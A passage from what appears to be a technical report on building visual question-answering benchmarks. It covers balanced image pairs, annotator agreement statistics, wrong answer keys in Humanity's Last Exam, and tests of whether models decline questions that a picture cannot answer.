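Pairing requires the collection to contain a similar picture with a different answer. Questions without such a picture are often the easiest to guess. No one could find one for "What color is the banana?" because the answer is nearly always yellow. VQA v2 kept such questions unpaired, so the balancing left some of the strongest language patterns in place. Paired photographs also match less closely than paired clip-art scenes, as Zhang, Goyal and colleagues expected, because two real scenes differ in many ways at once.

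In specialist fields, similarity is a poor guide for pairing images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead used patient records to pair microscope slides of tumours. The slides in each pair came from two patients at the same hospital with the same type of cancer, whose pathology reports disagreed on a finding such as dead tissue. But a report describes the whole specimen and a slide shows only one slice of it, so both slides may look the same on that finding. A model that reads them correctly will then be marked wrong on one of them.

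Building balanced pairs also takes a lot of labor. For VQA v2, a person had to look through up to 24 photographs for each of 614,000 questions. People then wrote ten new answers for each of the roughly 479,000 chosen photographs, nearly five million answers in all. Goyal and colleagues thought that showing more than 24 candidates might reduce the share of "not possible" responses, but decided it would be too slow and expensive. NaturalBench cut this work sharply, though people still had to check every item.

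Even if every question is paired with two images that have different answers, a model that sees only the question can still score up to 50%. If one photograph shows two dogs and its partner shows three, for example, answering "2" for both is right half the time. This limit matters for yes/no questions, where question-only networks had scored 78%, but not for counting and open questions, where their scores of 30% to 35% were already below it. On VQA v2, they still scored 31.55% on number questions and 27.37% on other questions.

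Balanced image pairs limit the question-only score of each model separately. If one model tends to answer "yes" and another "no", together they get both members of a pair right without seeing either photograph. *DatBench*, which pooled 27 models, could therefore find in 2026 that over 70% of VQA v2's items are solvable from text alone.

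## Two annotators and one key

VQA could collect answers from ten ordinary people per question because almost anyone can name the colour of a wall. This doesn't work when a question requires knowledge of chemistry, or when the evidence is scattered through a 27-minute video. Hiring ten chemists per question costs too much, and ten untrained people would mostly guess. Builders of harder benchmarks therefore have one person, often a specialist, write each question and a single answer key, then have one or two others check both.

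VQA's metric gave credit to any answer that enough annotators shared, and anyone who opened the dataset could see when ten annotators had split six to four. With a single key, readers can't tell whether every specialist would accept the answer or only its author would. Double annotation recovers some of that information, and how much depends on what the second annotator sees.

### Answering blind, approving, adjudicating

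In the strictest design, the second annotator answers the question from the image and any options, without seeing the key. If that answer differs from the key, the benchmark's builders review the item.

A second annotator can usually check a proposed key faster than they could answer the question from scratch. For very hard questions, showing the annotator the key may be the only practical design, because few people could find the answer on their own.

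When annotators disagree, many benchmark builders turn to adjudication. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Search, but Scan*, did this for ScholScan, a benchmark that gives a model whole academic papers and asks it to find the errors in them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted 3,500 candidate questions. Two domain experts reviewed each draft independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts rejected 1,700 drafts and revised 1,541 of the 1,800 they kept, leaving 259, about 7% of all drafts, unchanged. Most of the revisions concerned explanations and category labels, but the experts also rewrote 535 questions.

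### Agreement beyond chance

Builders who use two annotators usually report how often the two agreed. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who answer carelessly will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}\qquad P_e=\sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators answered at random but each gave every answer as often as they actually did. The shares of items to which the first and second annotators gave answer *k* are $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

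Suppose two people judge whether the key is right for 100 items, and agree on 90 of them.

| | Both say "yes" | They differ | Both say "no" | $P_e$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each says "yes" 90 times | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Each says "yes" 50 times | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the top row, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, because at least one annotator rejected 15 of the items but both rejected only 5. In the bottom row, both rejected 45 of the 55 items that at least one rejected. A builder who wants to find bad items cares mostly about the "no" answers, and most builders' results resemble the top row because most of their keys are right.

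Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more, provided every item has the same number of answers. It takes the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item (one pair in three if two of three people agree), averages this over the items to get $P_o$, and computes $P_e$ from everyone's answers pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

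$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows some items to have more judgements than others. It can also count a small difference between two answers as less disagreement than a large one, which suits counts and ratings.

### Choosing the chance term

The value of $P_e$ can affect kappa more than the annotators' answers do. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VPAC-Bench, a set of photographs of activities such as skiing or repairing something with a tool. The main label for each photograph is the stage the activity has reached, such as setting up or already under way. Two people labelled 120 of the photographs independently. They agreed on 86% of the labels on average, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.72.

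That figure rests on a $P_e$ of 0.50, which the researchers set themselves instead of computing it from the annotators' answers. (Statisticians usually call this version Bennett's S.) Their reason is that they chose each photograph because it lies near the boundary between two stages, so the annotator faces a choice between two answers. This is sensible for the stage label. But the 86% is an average over several fields, including whether the relevant person is visible and whether the image has a quality problem, and on fields like these one answer probably dominates. The same 86% gives very different kappas under other assumptions:

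| Assumption about the answers | $P_e$ | Kappa at 86% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally common answers | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Two equally common answers (Dai and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Two answers, split 80 to 20 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Two answers, split 90 to 10 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Dai and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.84, which accounts only for the random sampling of the 120 photographs, not for the choice of $P_e$. The two lower values in the table fall outside this interval. They also follow a common convention in calling 0.72 "substantial" agreement, under which 0.22 would be only "fair". A kappa is therefore hard to use without its $P_e$, but readers can recalculate it from the raw agreement and the frequency of each answer.

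Two annotators independently labelled only 120 of the 562 photographs used to test models, about a fifth. A third reviewer settled their disagreements, but the other 442 photographs received a manual review without a second independent label. If annotators would have disagreed on 14% of those too, about 60 have a label that a second annotator would have disputed.

### Wrong keys that survive two annotators

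No agreement statistic measures whether the agreed answer is true. Double annotation misses a wrong key when both people are wrong in the same way:

$$P(\text{missed})=P(\text{both wrong})\times P(\text{same wrong answer}\mid\text{both wrong})$$

If two annotators each answer 10% of four-option items wrongly and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items. If the three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, the annotators pick the same one in a third of those cases. They therefore agree on a wrong key for about 0.33% of items, or about 3 per 1,000, compared with 100 wrong keys per 1,000 from a single annotator.

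Real errors are often shared. Both people may look at the same blurred label, or have learned the same mistaken rule. If the two annotators' errors have correlation ρ and each has error rate *e*, then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

With ρ = 0.5 this is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%. Whatever misled both people probably pushed them to the same option, so let them coincide 80% of the time. (Both numbers are only illustrative.)

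| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Same wrong answer, if both wrong | 33% | 80% |
| Wrong keys missed per 1,000 items | 3 | 44 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 90% |

Annotators who share their errors miss about thirteen times as many wrong keys as those who don't, and they also agree more often. If a builder reported only the agreement rate, the benchmark with more undetected wrong keys would look better. Yes/no questions are the most vulnerable to this problem because they have only one wrong answer, so two annotators who are both wrong always agree. Offering many answer options helps, as does choosing annotators who did not train together.

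### Solving without the key in AgentVidBench

*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 questions about 71 videos. Each question requires evidence from several moments in its video and has 26 options, so guessing earns 3.85%. For each question, one member of the five-person team wrote the text, options, key and explanation, and two others then solved it without seeing the key. The paper reports what this changed.

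Fleiss' kappa over the three answers was 0.826. With 26 options, annotators would rarely agree by chance. If the answers were spread evenly, $P_e$ would be about 0.04, and a kappa of 0.826 would mean that any two annotators agreed about 83% of the time. That is lower than the agreement rate in VPAC-Bench, although the kappa is higher.

The blind answers led the team to flag 22 questions, either because a reviewer had chosen another option or because the wording was ambiguous. The team then corrected seven keys, replaced one question and clarified the wording of 23 others without changing their answers. So about 7% of the keys were initially wrong, even though an author had studied the video and written out the solution. Those errors matter in a benchmark this small, where a single question separated GPT-5 (29%) from Claude Opus 4.7 (30%) when the models had to answer in a single turn.

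Seven is also a minimum, since a wrong key that both reviewers reached independently would go undetected. The 26 options reduce this risk less than their number suggests. For questions with a numerical answer, the team filled the options with nearby whole numbers, so two viewers who miss the same brief event will both count one too few and likely find that number among the options. An and colleagues also checked some models' answers for cases the reviewers had not anticipated.

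### Approving an answer on view

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, used the cheaper design on a larger scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four questions with answers for each of 540 images, one from the image alone and three based on an existing question or on smaller sub-questions. Annotators saw the image, the question and the proposed answer. They marked the answer correct or incorrect, rated their confidence, and typed a correction where they thought it needed one. Each item got two or three judgements, so the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.86. The annotators' verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time.

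The 98.3% is not directly comparable with the 83% in AgentVidBench, because agreeing on "correct" or "incorrect" is much easier than agreeing on one of 26 options. After correction for chance, agreement on the two benchmarks is close, at 0.86 and 0.83.

Approval fixes the second factor in the earlier formula at 1, because every reviewer who passes a wrong key endorses the same answer the author gave. Whether a wrong key survives then depends on how often reviewers miss an error they are looking at, and there is reason to think that seeing the answer makes them miss more. A reviewer who checks whether an answer fits can stop as soon as it does. If the question is ambiguous, that reviewer may never notice the other reading, whereas a blind solver might choose it and expose the problem.

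The reviewers in this benchmark did, however, correct 42.8% of the answers to questions that the model had written from the image alone, and between 11.7% and 21.9% of the answers in the other three groups. But poor answers are easier to reject than plausible ones, so these rates don't settle whether seeing the answers biased the reviewers. To test this directly, researchers could plant errors in a set of keys, show the keys to one group of reviewers, have another group solve the same items without the keys, and count how many errors each group caught.

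The 98.3% agreement on questions written from the image alone does not show that the corrections are reliable either, because it describes the annotators' verdicts, while many of the final keys are answers that the annotators typed in themselves. The researchers chose among those by grouping answers with the same meaning and taking the largest group, with ties going to corrections made with high confidence. For the image-only questions, disagreement was 1.7% and alpha was 0.86, which implies an expected disagreement of 0.017/0.14, or about 0.12. With a yes/no verdict, this happens when annotators mark only 6% or 7% of the answers as incorrect, yet they corrected 42.8%. Perhaps they often edited answers they had marked as correct.

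### A second pass or better instructions

*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a second person adds by reviewing image labels that someone else has already made. Workers from four annotation companies and Amazon Mechanical Turk outlined surgical instruments in 4,050 frames from videos of keyhole surgery, producing 57,648 outlines. At the companies, a more experienced employee then checked every outline and changed any that seemed to need it, as companies normally do before delivery.

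The researchers scored the outlines before and after this pass by their overlap with reference outlines (twice the shared area, divided by the sum of the two areas). With detailed instructions, the extra pass left the median score unchanged at two of the four companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors, such as a missed instrument, remained.

Instructions with example pictures improved the outlines far more than the review did. Separate groups of workers received 168 words of text, 446 words of text, or 961 words with example pictures. *From Annotation to Validation* (Raedsch, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the same lead researcher, reports that longer text alone brought no measurable benefit and sometimes did harm. It recommends saving the review pass for images with features that make a correction likely.

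A likely reason is that the reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators. If the instructions don't cover an instrument half hidden behind tissue, both may make the same mistake. The result applies only partly to benchmark questions, because an outline can be slightly off and a median can hide rare gross errors, while a key is either right or wrong. Still, AgentVidBench's figures are consistent with the result, since its team clarified the wording of questions three times as often as it corrected keys.

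### Expert review in Humanity's Last Exam

Few benchmarks have put as much expertise into their keys as Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, about 14% of them with images. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it with specialists from around the world. The journal version appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Each contributor wrote a question, a key and a rationale, meaning a worked solution. The items then went through several stages:

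1. Leading models tried the question, and it advanced only if they failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field gave each question one to three reviews, and contributors revised their questions in response.
3. Organisers and reviewers chose the final set from the best-rated questions.
4. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors, had people solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a model could answer with a simple web search. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, adds that a backup pool supplied replacements for some of the questions removed.

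The second-stage reviewers could see the keys they were approving, and their check was weak. They did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes, as it would for many of these questions. The first stage also made their job harder, because a filter for difficulty lets wrong keys through. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, almost all of those 2,100 would have advanced, making up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

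Later audits found similar error rates. In the builders' own audit, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the keys. For biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count. The seven-point difference comes from questions where one expert objected but the panel did not uphold the objection, so accepting every objection would have changed many sound keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions without images and found 16 keys that were wrong or physically impossible. It also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires a maximum number of load cycles. Its key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

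In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 items. Outside specialists judged each question, key and rationale, and several leading models attempted each item eight times. In-house experts then weighed the specialists' judgments and the models' answers. When an item looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. In total, 668 items passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after revision, and 689 remained uncertain.

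The three-quarters figure overstates how much of HLE was wrong. Many of the revisions repaired only the rationale, which isn't used in scoring. The uncertain group includes items from subjects such as the humanities and engineering, where Zhai and colleagues did not think they could settle the answers reliably. The models' scores allow a better estimate. Among questions without images, GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those whose question or key had changed and 9.95 points overall. If its scores on the other items stayed the same, the changed items made up about 26% of the set. The other models' gains imply between 24% and 29%.

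Even this may be too high. One revised item concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The old key was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences, and the new key is exactly 1. The new answer is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the old one, so the problem was as much an ambiguous question as a wrong key. The evidence for changing keys also included the models' attempts. If the experts relied on those attempts where they were unsure, some keys became closer to the models' answers, and scores would rise partly for that reason. The models scored between 8% and 20% on these items before the changes and between 43% and 52% afterwards.

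The physics review and these score comparisons covered only questions without images. The error rate for the roughly 350 HLE items with images is therefore extrapolated from text questions, and images can introduce other flaws, such as illegible labels.

A cautious builder could keep only the 668 items that Zhai and colleagues passed unchanged. Scores would be less precise, since the margin of sampling error for a model that scores 50% is about 4 points with 668 questions and 2 points with 2,500. This loss of precision is small if the items left out include most of the wrong keys, because when a sixth of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only about 83%.

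## Questions the picture cannot answer, 2018 to 2026

A second annotator can catch a wrong answer in the key, but some questions have no correct answer because the picture does not contain the information needed. VQA's workers looked at each photograph while writing their questions, so they mostly asked about things they could see. VizWiz's questions came from blind people who could not see the photographs they were asking about.

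VizWiz began as a phone app, released in 2011, that let blind people photograph something, record a spoken question about it and receive an answer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned more than 31,000 of these questions into a dataset, after removing pictures that could identify anyone. Some people had asked for an expiry date or an oven setting that nobody could find in the photograph.

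### How VizWiz recorded "unanswerable"

Ten workers answered each question, as in VQA, but with two extra instructions. They had to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to use (for example, all black or badly blurred) and "unanswerable" if the picture did not contain the answer. Gurari and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable when at least half of the workers gave one of these replies, which happened for 28.63% of the questions.

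The threshold of one half is a choice. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) reused VizWiz questions to train a model to decline to answer, and required seven votes out of ten instead.

Models could earn credit for answering "unanswerable", which was scored like any other answer. One network trained only on VizWiz scored 46.5% overall, compared with 75% for people. It scored 80.5% on the unanswerable questions and 26.4% on the large group whose answers were not a number or a yes or no. When each type is weighted by its frequency, the unanswerable questions account for about 60% of the network's overall score, which shows that it had mainly learned to recognise unusable photographs.

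In VizWiz, a program that saw only the photograph predicted which questions were unanswerable with an average precision of 64, and adding the question raised this to 71.7. In VQA, the question's wording had predicted whether annotators would disagree, and adding the picture had helped very little. The difference probably comes from who took the pictures. Blind people took the VizWiz photographs, and a finger over the lens can make a question unanswerable however it is worded.

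### Five causes

*Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) examined 29,921 VizWiz questions and 15,034 VQA v2 questions whose ten answers were not all identical. For each question, five new workers saw the picture, the question and the answers, and ticked all that applied from a list of nine reasons why the answers differed. A reason counted if at least two workers ticked it.

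Ambiguity was the most common reason for differing answers, at 81.3% of the questions, followed by differences in detail such as "plane" and "Boeing" (72.9%) and synonyms (68.3%). Careless or malicious answers accounted for only 1.1%. The figure for ambiguity is probably too high, because workers usually ticked it together with detail or synonyms, and answers such as "plane" and "Boeing" hardly show that a question has two readings. The datasets differed most on image quality and difficulty. Workers blamed a poor image for 23.8% of the VizWiz questions and 2.6% of those from VQA v2. They blamed difficulty, meaning that the question needed expertise or a lot of effort, for about 3% of the VizWiz questions and 12% of those from VQA v2.

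Unanswerable questions have five main causes, leaving aside wording, carelessness and difficulty, since a difficult question still has an answer. Most of the examples below come from *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of deliberately unanswerable questions. The elephant example comes from VQA v2, and the false-premise example uses the library chart at the start of this report, which shows 390 loans in May.

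| Cause | Example | What would repair the item |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable image | Are there any novels in the TV stand cabinet? (The titles are too small to read.) | A sharper picture |
| Object absent, hidden or out of frame | Does the building on the corner have less than five floors? (The photograph cuts it off at the third.) | A different picture |
| False premise | Why did the library lend no books in May? | A new question |
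| Missing outside information | Is the event celebrating a new school opening? (The picture shows only a ribbon-cutting.) | A caption or other context |
| Several valid answers | Where are the baby elephants? (On the right, on the grass, next to their mother.) | More precise wording |

### Testing for each cause

The simplest test is to let annotators say that a question has no answer. Without that option they have to guess, and two people guessing on a yes/no question agree half the time, so an unanswerable item can pass double annotation by luck. NaturalBench therefore gave its annotators an "Unanswerable" option. This works well for unreadable pictures and missing objects, but less well for ambiguous questions, because an annotator who sees only one reading has no reason to choose it.

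When a question is ambiguous, a second person who answers it without the key may read it differently. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems with several images, also requires an explicit judgment. After a first annotator checks a problem, an auditor working blind rates whether it is well posed and flags ambiguous statements and misleading pictures.

When a question depends on information outside the picture, annotators need a rule about what counts as evidence. For VPAC-Bench, the set of activity photographs from the previous section, Dai and colleagues told annotators to use only what the image shows, and not to infer earlier or later events or what usually happens in such a scene. Without such a rule, an annotator may assume that the ribbon-cutting is for a shop and confidently answer "no".

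Checking a question about objects requires someone to search the whole picture. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a false premise misleads a model, sampled 200 items and checked whether each object mentioned in the question was present or absent as labelled. The check confirmed 95.3% of the "present" labels and 99.1% of the "absent" ones. If an object were wrongly labelled absent, a sound question would be treated as having a false premise, and a model that spotted the object would be marked wrong.

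Annotators also need the picture at full resolution and a way to enlarge it. Otherwise they may report an item as unreadable when only their copy of it is. This matters in many cases, since 52% of the 926 unanswerable questions that He and Chen collected are labelled "too small or low resolution". Other labels include "occluded or not visible" (44%) and "cropped or out of frame" (11%), and a question can have several. Only 1.7% of the questions needed outside information.

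Ambiguity is the hardest cause to test for, since people disagree about what counts. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) therefore defines a question as ambiguous when a sensible reader would need a further constraint, such as a time, place or unit, to settle on one correct answer. A question about an image is also ambiguous if the key evidence is blurred or not visible. A language model first applied the definition and gave a reason of up to 30 words. Two annotators then reviewed the questions it had flagged, with a kappa of 0.74.

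That kappa is weak evidence about questions with images, because only 16 of the 200 ambiguous questions in Ji's final set came with one. Ji's totals also imply that the model judged the chart questions from their text alone. It flagged 86% of them as ambiguous, compared with 1% of the questions about scanned manuals. A question such as "In which month did the library lend the most books?" is ambiguous without the chart. People then reviewed only the flagged questions, so nobody looked for ambiguous ones among those the model passed.

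Models scored 17.6% on the 200 ambiguous questions and 23.5% on 200 clear ones. Lower scores on ambiguous questions are expected, but with so few questions in each set, the six-point gap could be due to which ones happened to be included.

### Deleting, repairing and keeping

Benchmark builders usually delete questions they find unanswerable. In *OneSearch-VL* (2026), which tests models that search the web about an image, reviewers reject any candidate with an ambiguous visual reference or an indeterminate answer. Other builders repair questions where they can. For *LongVQUBench* (2026), a benchmark on the quality of long videos, experts reviewed the questions in several rounds, rewrote the ambiguous ones and added more precise time references. Ji had a language model rewrite ambiguous questions so that the evidence determines the answer.

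A third group of benchmarks keeps questions the picture cannot answer, or creates them on purpose, with "cannot be answered" as the correct answer. These benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer. Ordinary benchmarks cannot test this, because every question has an answer and guessing carries no penalty.

### Unsolvable Problem Detection

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, made their questions by breaking sound ones. They started from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, and first removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the image. Then they spoiled the rest in three ways:

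- Absent answer: they deleted the correct option (820 questions).
- Incompatible answer set: they swapped in the options of another question (919).
- Incompatible question: they swapped in the image of another question (356).

Each change can leave a question answerable. Removing the best option may make the second best defensible, and a random image may happen to suit the question. Miyai and colleagues checked the results by hand and removed such cases. In the third setting, they also left out questions that fit almost any picture, such as a request for the correct caption.

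Their main score, dual accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers the original question correctly and also declines the spoiled one:

$$\text{Dual accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{original}_i\text{ answered correctly}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{spoiled}_i\text{ declined}]$$

This works like the balanced pairs of VQA v2. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. If the correct option has been deleted, naming it also counts as declining.

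The scores below are percentages, and they are historical because both models date from 2024. "No hint" means that the prompt didn't mention declining to answer. "Extra option" means that the answer choices included one such as "None of the above".

| | GPT-4o, original questions | GPT-4o, no hint | GPT-4o, extra option | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, original questions | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, no hint | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, extra option |
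|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 86.0 | 4.5 | 29.4 |
| Incompatible answer set | 80.5 | 56.1 | 68.9 | 82.5 | 5.5 | 37.0 |
| Incompatible question | 76.4 | 65.2 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 2.5 | 50.6 |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, beat GPT-4o on the original questions but almost never declined to answer the unanswerable ones without a hint. Miyai and colleagues found little correlation between the two abilities across models. Some of the low scores may reflect the multiple-choice format more than poor understanding, because the format implies that one of the options is right, and a person might also pick the nearest one. The extra option removes that implication, but scores were still far below those on the original questions.

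### Harder to spot: TUBench and MMPCBench

According to He and colleagues, a question paired with a random image is too easy to recognise as a mismatch. For their benchmark, TUBench, people used ten strategies to write unanswerable questions that closely fit their pictures. In photographs, the missing detail might be hidden, too small or outside the frame. In screenshots of code, annotators added a random function, left out a variable's starting value or cut a line short. In geometry problems they removed a condition, and in tables they blanked out a cell. The benchmark has 1,151 unanswerable and 1,203 answerable questions.

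In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of the 28 models at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average accuracy of 69.2%. Calling every question answerable would score about 51%. The model gave both a correct answer and a correct explanation in only 41% of cases.

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) widened the range of faults to 12. Besides missing evidence, these include text that contradicts the picture, two pictures that contradict each other, and images with about 30%, 50% or 80% of the important visual content removed. The prompt never mentions a possible fault. A model has to point it out and gets no credit for silently correcting it.

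On average, the 14 models pointed out the fault in 33.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 40.2% and GPT-5.1 in 31.7%, while the open Qwen3-VL models ranged from 53.3% to 60.0%. Models that write out their reasoning often mentioned the fault there but not in the reply. Three language models judged whether each reply pointed out the fault. They agreed with human annotators 78% of the time on a sample of 180, so small differences between models mean little.

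### Checking that the unanswerable is unanswerable

An answer key can wrongly mark a question as unanswerable. MMPCBench began with 12,000 candidates that three language models had produced by altering existing questions. Two models other than the one that made the change then checked whether each candidate had the intended fault and was truly unanswerable, and 4,832 passed. Two graduate students reviewed each of these (kappa 0.85), with a third settling disagreements, and 3,146 remained. The students thus rejected about a third of the questions that two models had approved, though some may have failed only because the fault belonged in another category.

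He and Chen had a similar loss with VAD-R, their set of unedited photographs. A language model wrote both answerable and unanswerable questions. To reduce shortcuts, He and Chen trained a small classifier to guess from the question text alone whether a question was answerable, and kept roughly the third on which it did worst. This left 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared each with its photograph, and only 926 got a confidence score of at least 0.8.

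The shortcut filter may have caused part of this loss. A question that the first model had wrongly labelled unanswerable would read like an answerable one, so the classifier would disagree with the label and the filter would keep the question. The difficulty filter in Humanity's Last Exam similarly let through questions with wrong answer keys. But a low confidence score doesn't prove that a question was answerable, so the 3,140 rejected questions include an unknown number of sound ones.

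One human expert then checked 100 of the test questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and found 93 correct, 6 wrong and 1 borderline. If all six errors were in the unanswerable half, about 12% of the answer keys in that half would be wrong.

The same kind of classifier found strong shortcuts in the older benchmarks. In the absent-answer setting of Unsolvable Problem Detection, it identified the questions made unanswerable with 99.8% accuracy from the question and options alone. In TUBench's tables, the picture alone gave 99.7% accuracy, presumably because the blanked cells are easy to see. He and Chen call this leakage. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, unlike the models Miyai and colleagues tested, so its accuracy shows that a cue exists but not that those models used it. Leakage is most dangerous when someone trains a model to decline questions on such data and then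 tests it on similar data.

### Asked directly, and asked to judge

He and Chen tested 11 models on VAD-R with two prompts. One contained only the picture and the question. The other first asked the model whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the picture, yes or no.

| | Declines unanswerable questions when asked directly | Recognises unanswerable questions when asked to judge | Accepts answerable questions when asked to judge |
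|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 86.0 | 93.3 |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4 | 78.0 | 77.2 |

The middle column makes sense only alongside the last. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions, but it also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones, so much of its score comes from rejecting questions of either kind. GPT-5.4 mini judged both kinds correctly about 90% of the time, but when it wasn't asked to judge answerability, it declined only 11.9% of the unanswerable questions. For that model at least, the problem is how it responds to questions rather than what it can see.

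These are small and mid-sized models, not the strongest of 2026. One of the eight open models, Qwen3.6-27B, scored highest at judging answerability (91.3% over both kinds), but it had an advantage because it had been used to choose which unanswerable questions to keep.

A single score for declining to answer can also hide how a model's performance varies with the reason a question is unanswerable. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activations of a small open model to make it decline more readily when it should. The method worked best when the image or the options didn't match the question. It helped less when the only fault was a missing correct option, which the model can detect only by working out the answer first.

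### What deletion can cost

Deleting questions that seem unanswerable can remove valid ones from a benchmark. The evidence for deletion is usually that an annotator could not answer, which can happen even when the picture contains the answer. A faint fracture can look the same as no fracture to someone who isn't a radiologist, and a small sign can be illegible in a browser window but clear after zooming in.

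Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 are unanswerable and 100 are sound but need an expert or a close look. One ordinary annotator flags all of the first group and 60 of the second. Deleting what the annotator flagged removes 110 items, more than half of them sound. Now take two models that both get 80% of the other 850 items right, while one gets 30% of the hard items and the other 70%. On all 950 sound items the better model leads by 4.2 points. After the deletion it leads by 1.8. (The numbers are invented, but the effect needs only that annotators and weak models find the same items hard.)

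Relabelling the flagged items as unanswerable would be worse than deleting them, because a better model would then lose a point each time it found the answer to a hard one. He and colleagues accept a milder form of this problem in TUBench, where "unanswerable" means that an average person could not answer just by looking. They concede that someone who had attended the ribbon-cutting might know what it was for. That exception matters little because the knowledge isn't in the picture, whereas an X-ray does contain the evidence that a trained reader uses.

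One person can show that a question is answerable by giving an answer and pointing to the evidence for it. Showing that it is unanswerable takes more proof, because every qualified person has to fail, and one annotator's failure is weak evidence of that.

Builders can therefore answer the objection by having more people check doubtful items before deleting any. For *VISTAQA* (2026), whose questions must be answerable from the image alone, a second verifier independently reviewed every item. At least two senior researchers then resolved ambiguous cases and disagreements by consensus. In the example above, two specialists might each fail on 10% of the hard items, independently of each other. If the builder deleted only the items that both failed, the benchmark would lose about one sound item instead of 60.

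As with wrong answer keys, the weak point is that reviewers' errors may not be independent. Two reviewers who look at the same shrunken image will make the same mistake, and a senior reviewer adds little without the skill the first annotator lacked. Extra reviewers also cost the most in specialist fields, where a lay annotator's judgment that a question cannot be answered is least reliable.

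## Removing items that need no picture, 2023 to 2026

A question with exactly one right answer still fails to test vision if it can be answered without the picture. VQA v2's paired photographs had reduced this problem for a while, but it returned with large language models. The question-only networks of 2015 had to learn from VQA's own training questions that the answer to "how many" is often "2", whereas a large language model has already learned geography, biology and what exam questions tend to look like before it is tested on a benchmark.

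*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives examples of benchmark items that can be answered without the picture. One asks "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which needs no map, and another asks "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" The researchers gave six popular benchmarks to 22 language models that cannot take images. Without images, Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions where random guessing earns 22.1%. For 57.2% of the items in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at least six of eight large models answered correctly from the text.

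An item's options can reveal its answer as much as its question can. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an item that asks for the labels of five stages of a virus infection in a figure. Each option lists the stages in some order. The language model Llama-3-70B replied that it could not see the image, but reasoned that the standard order pointed to option A, which was correct.

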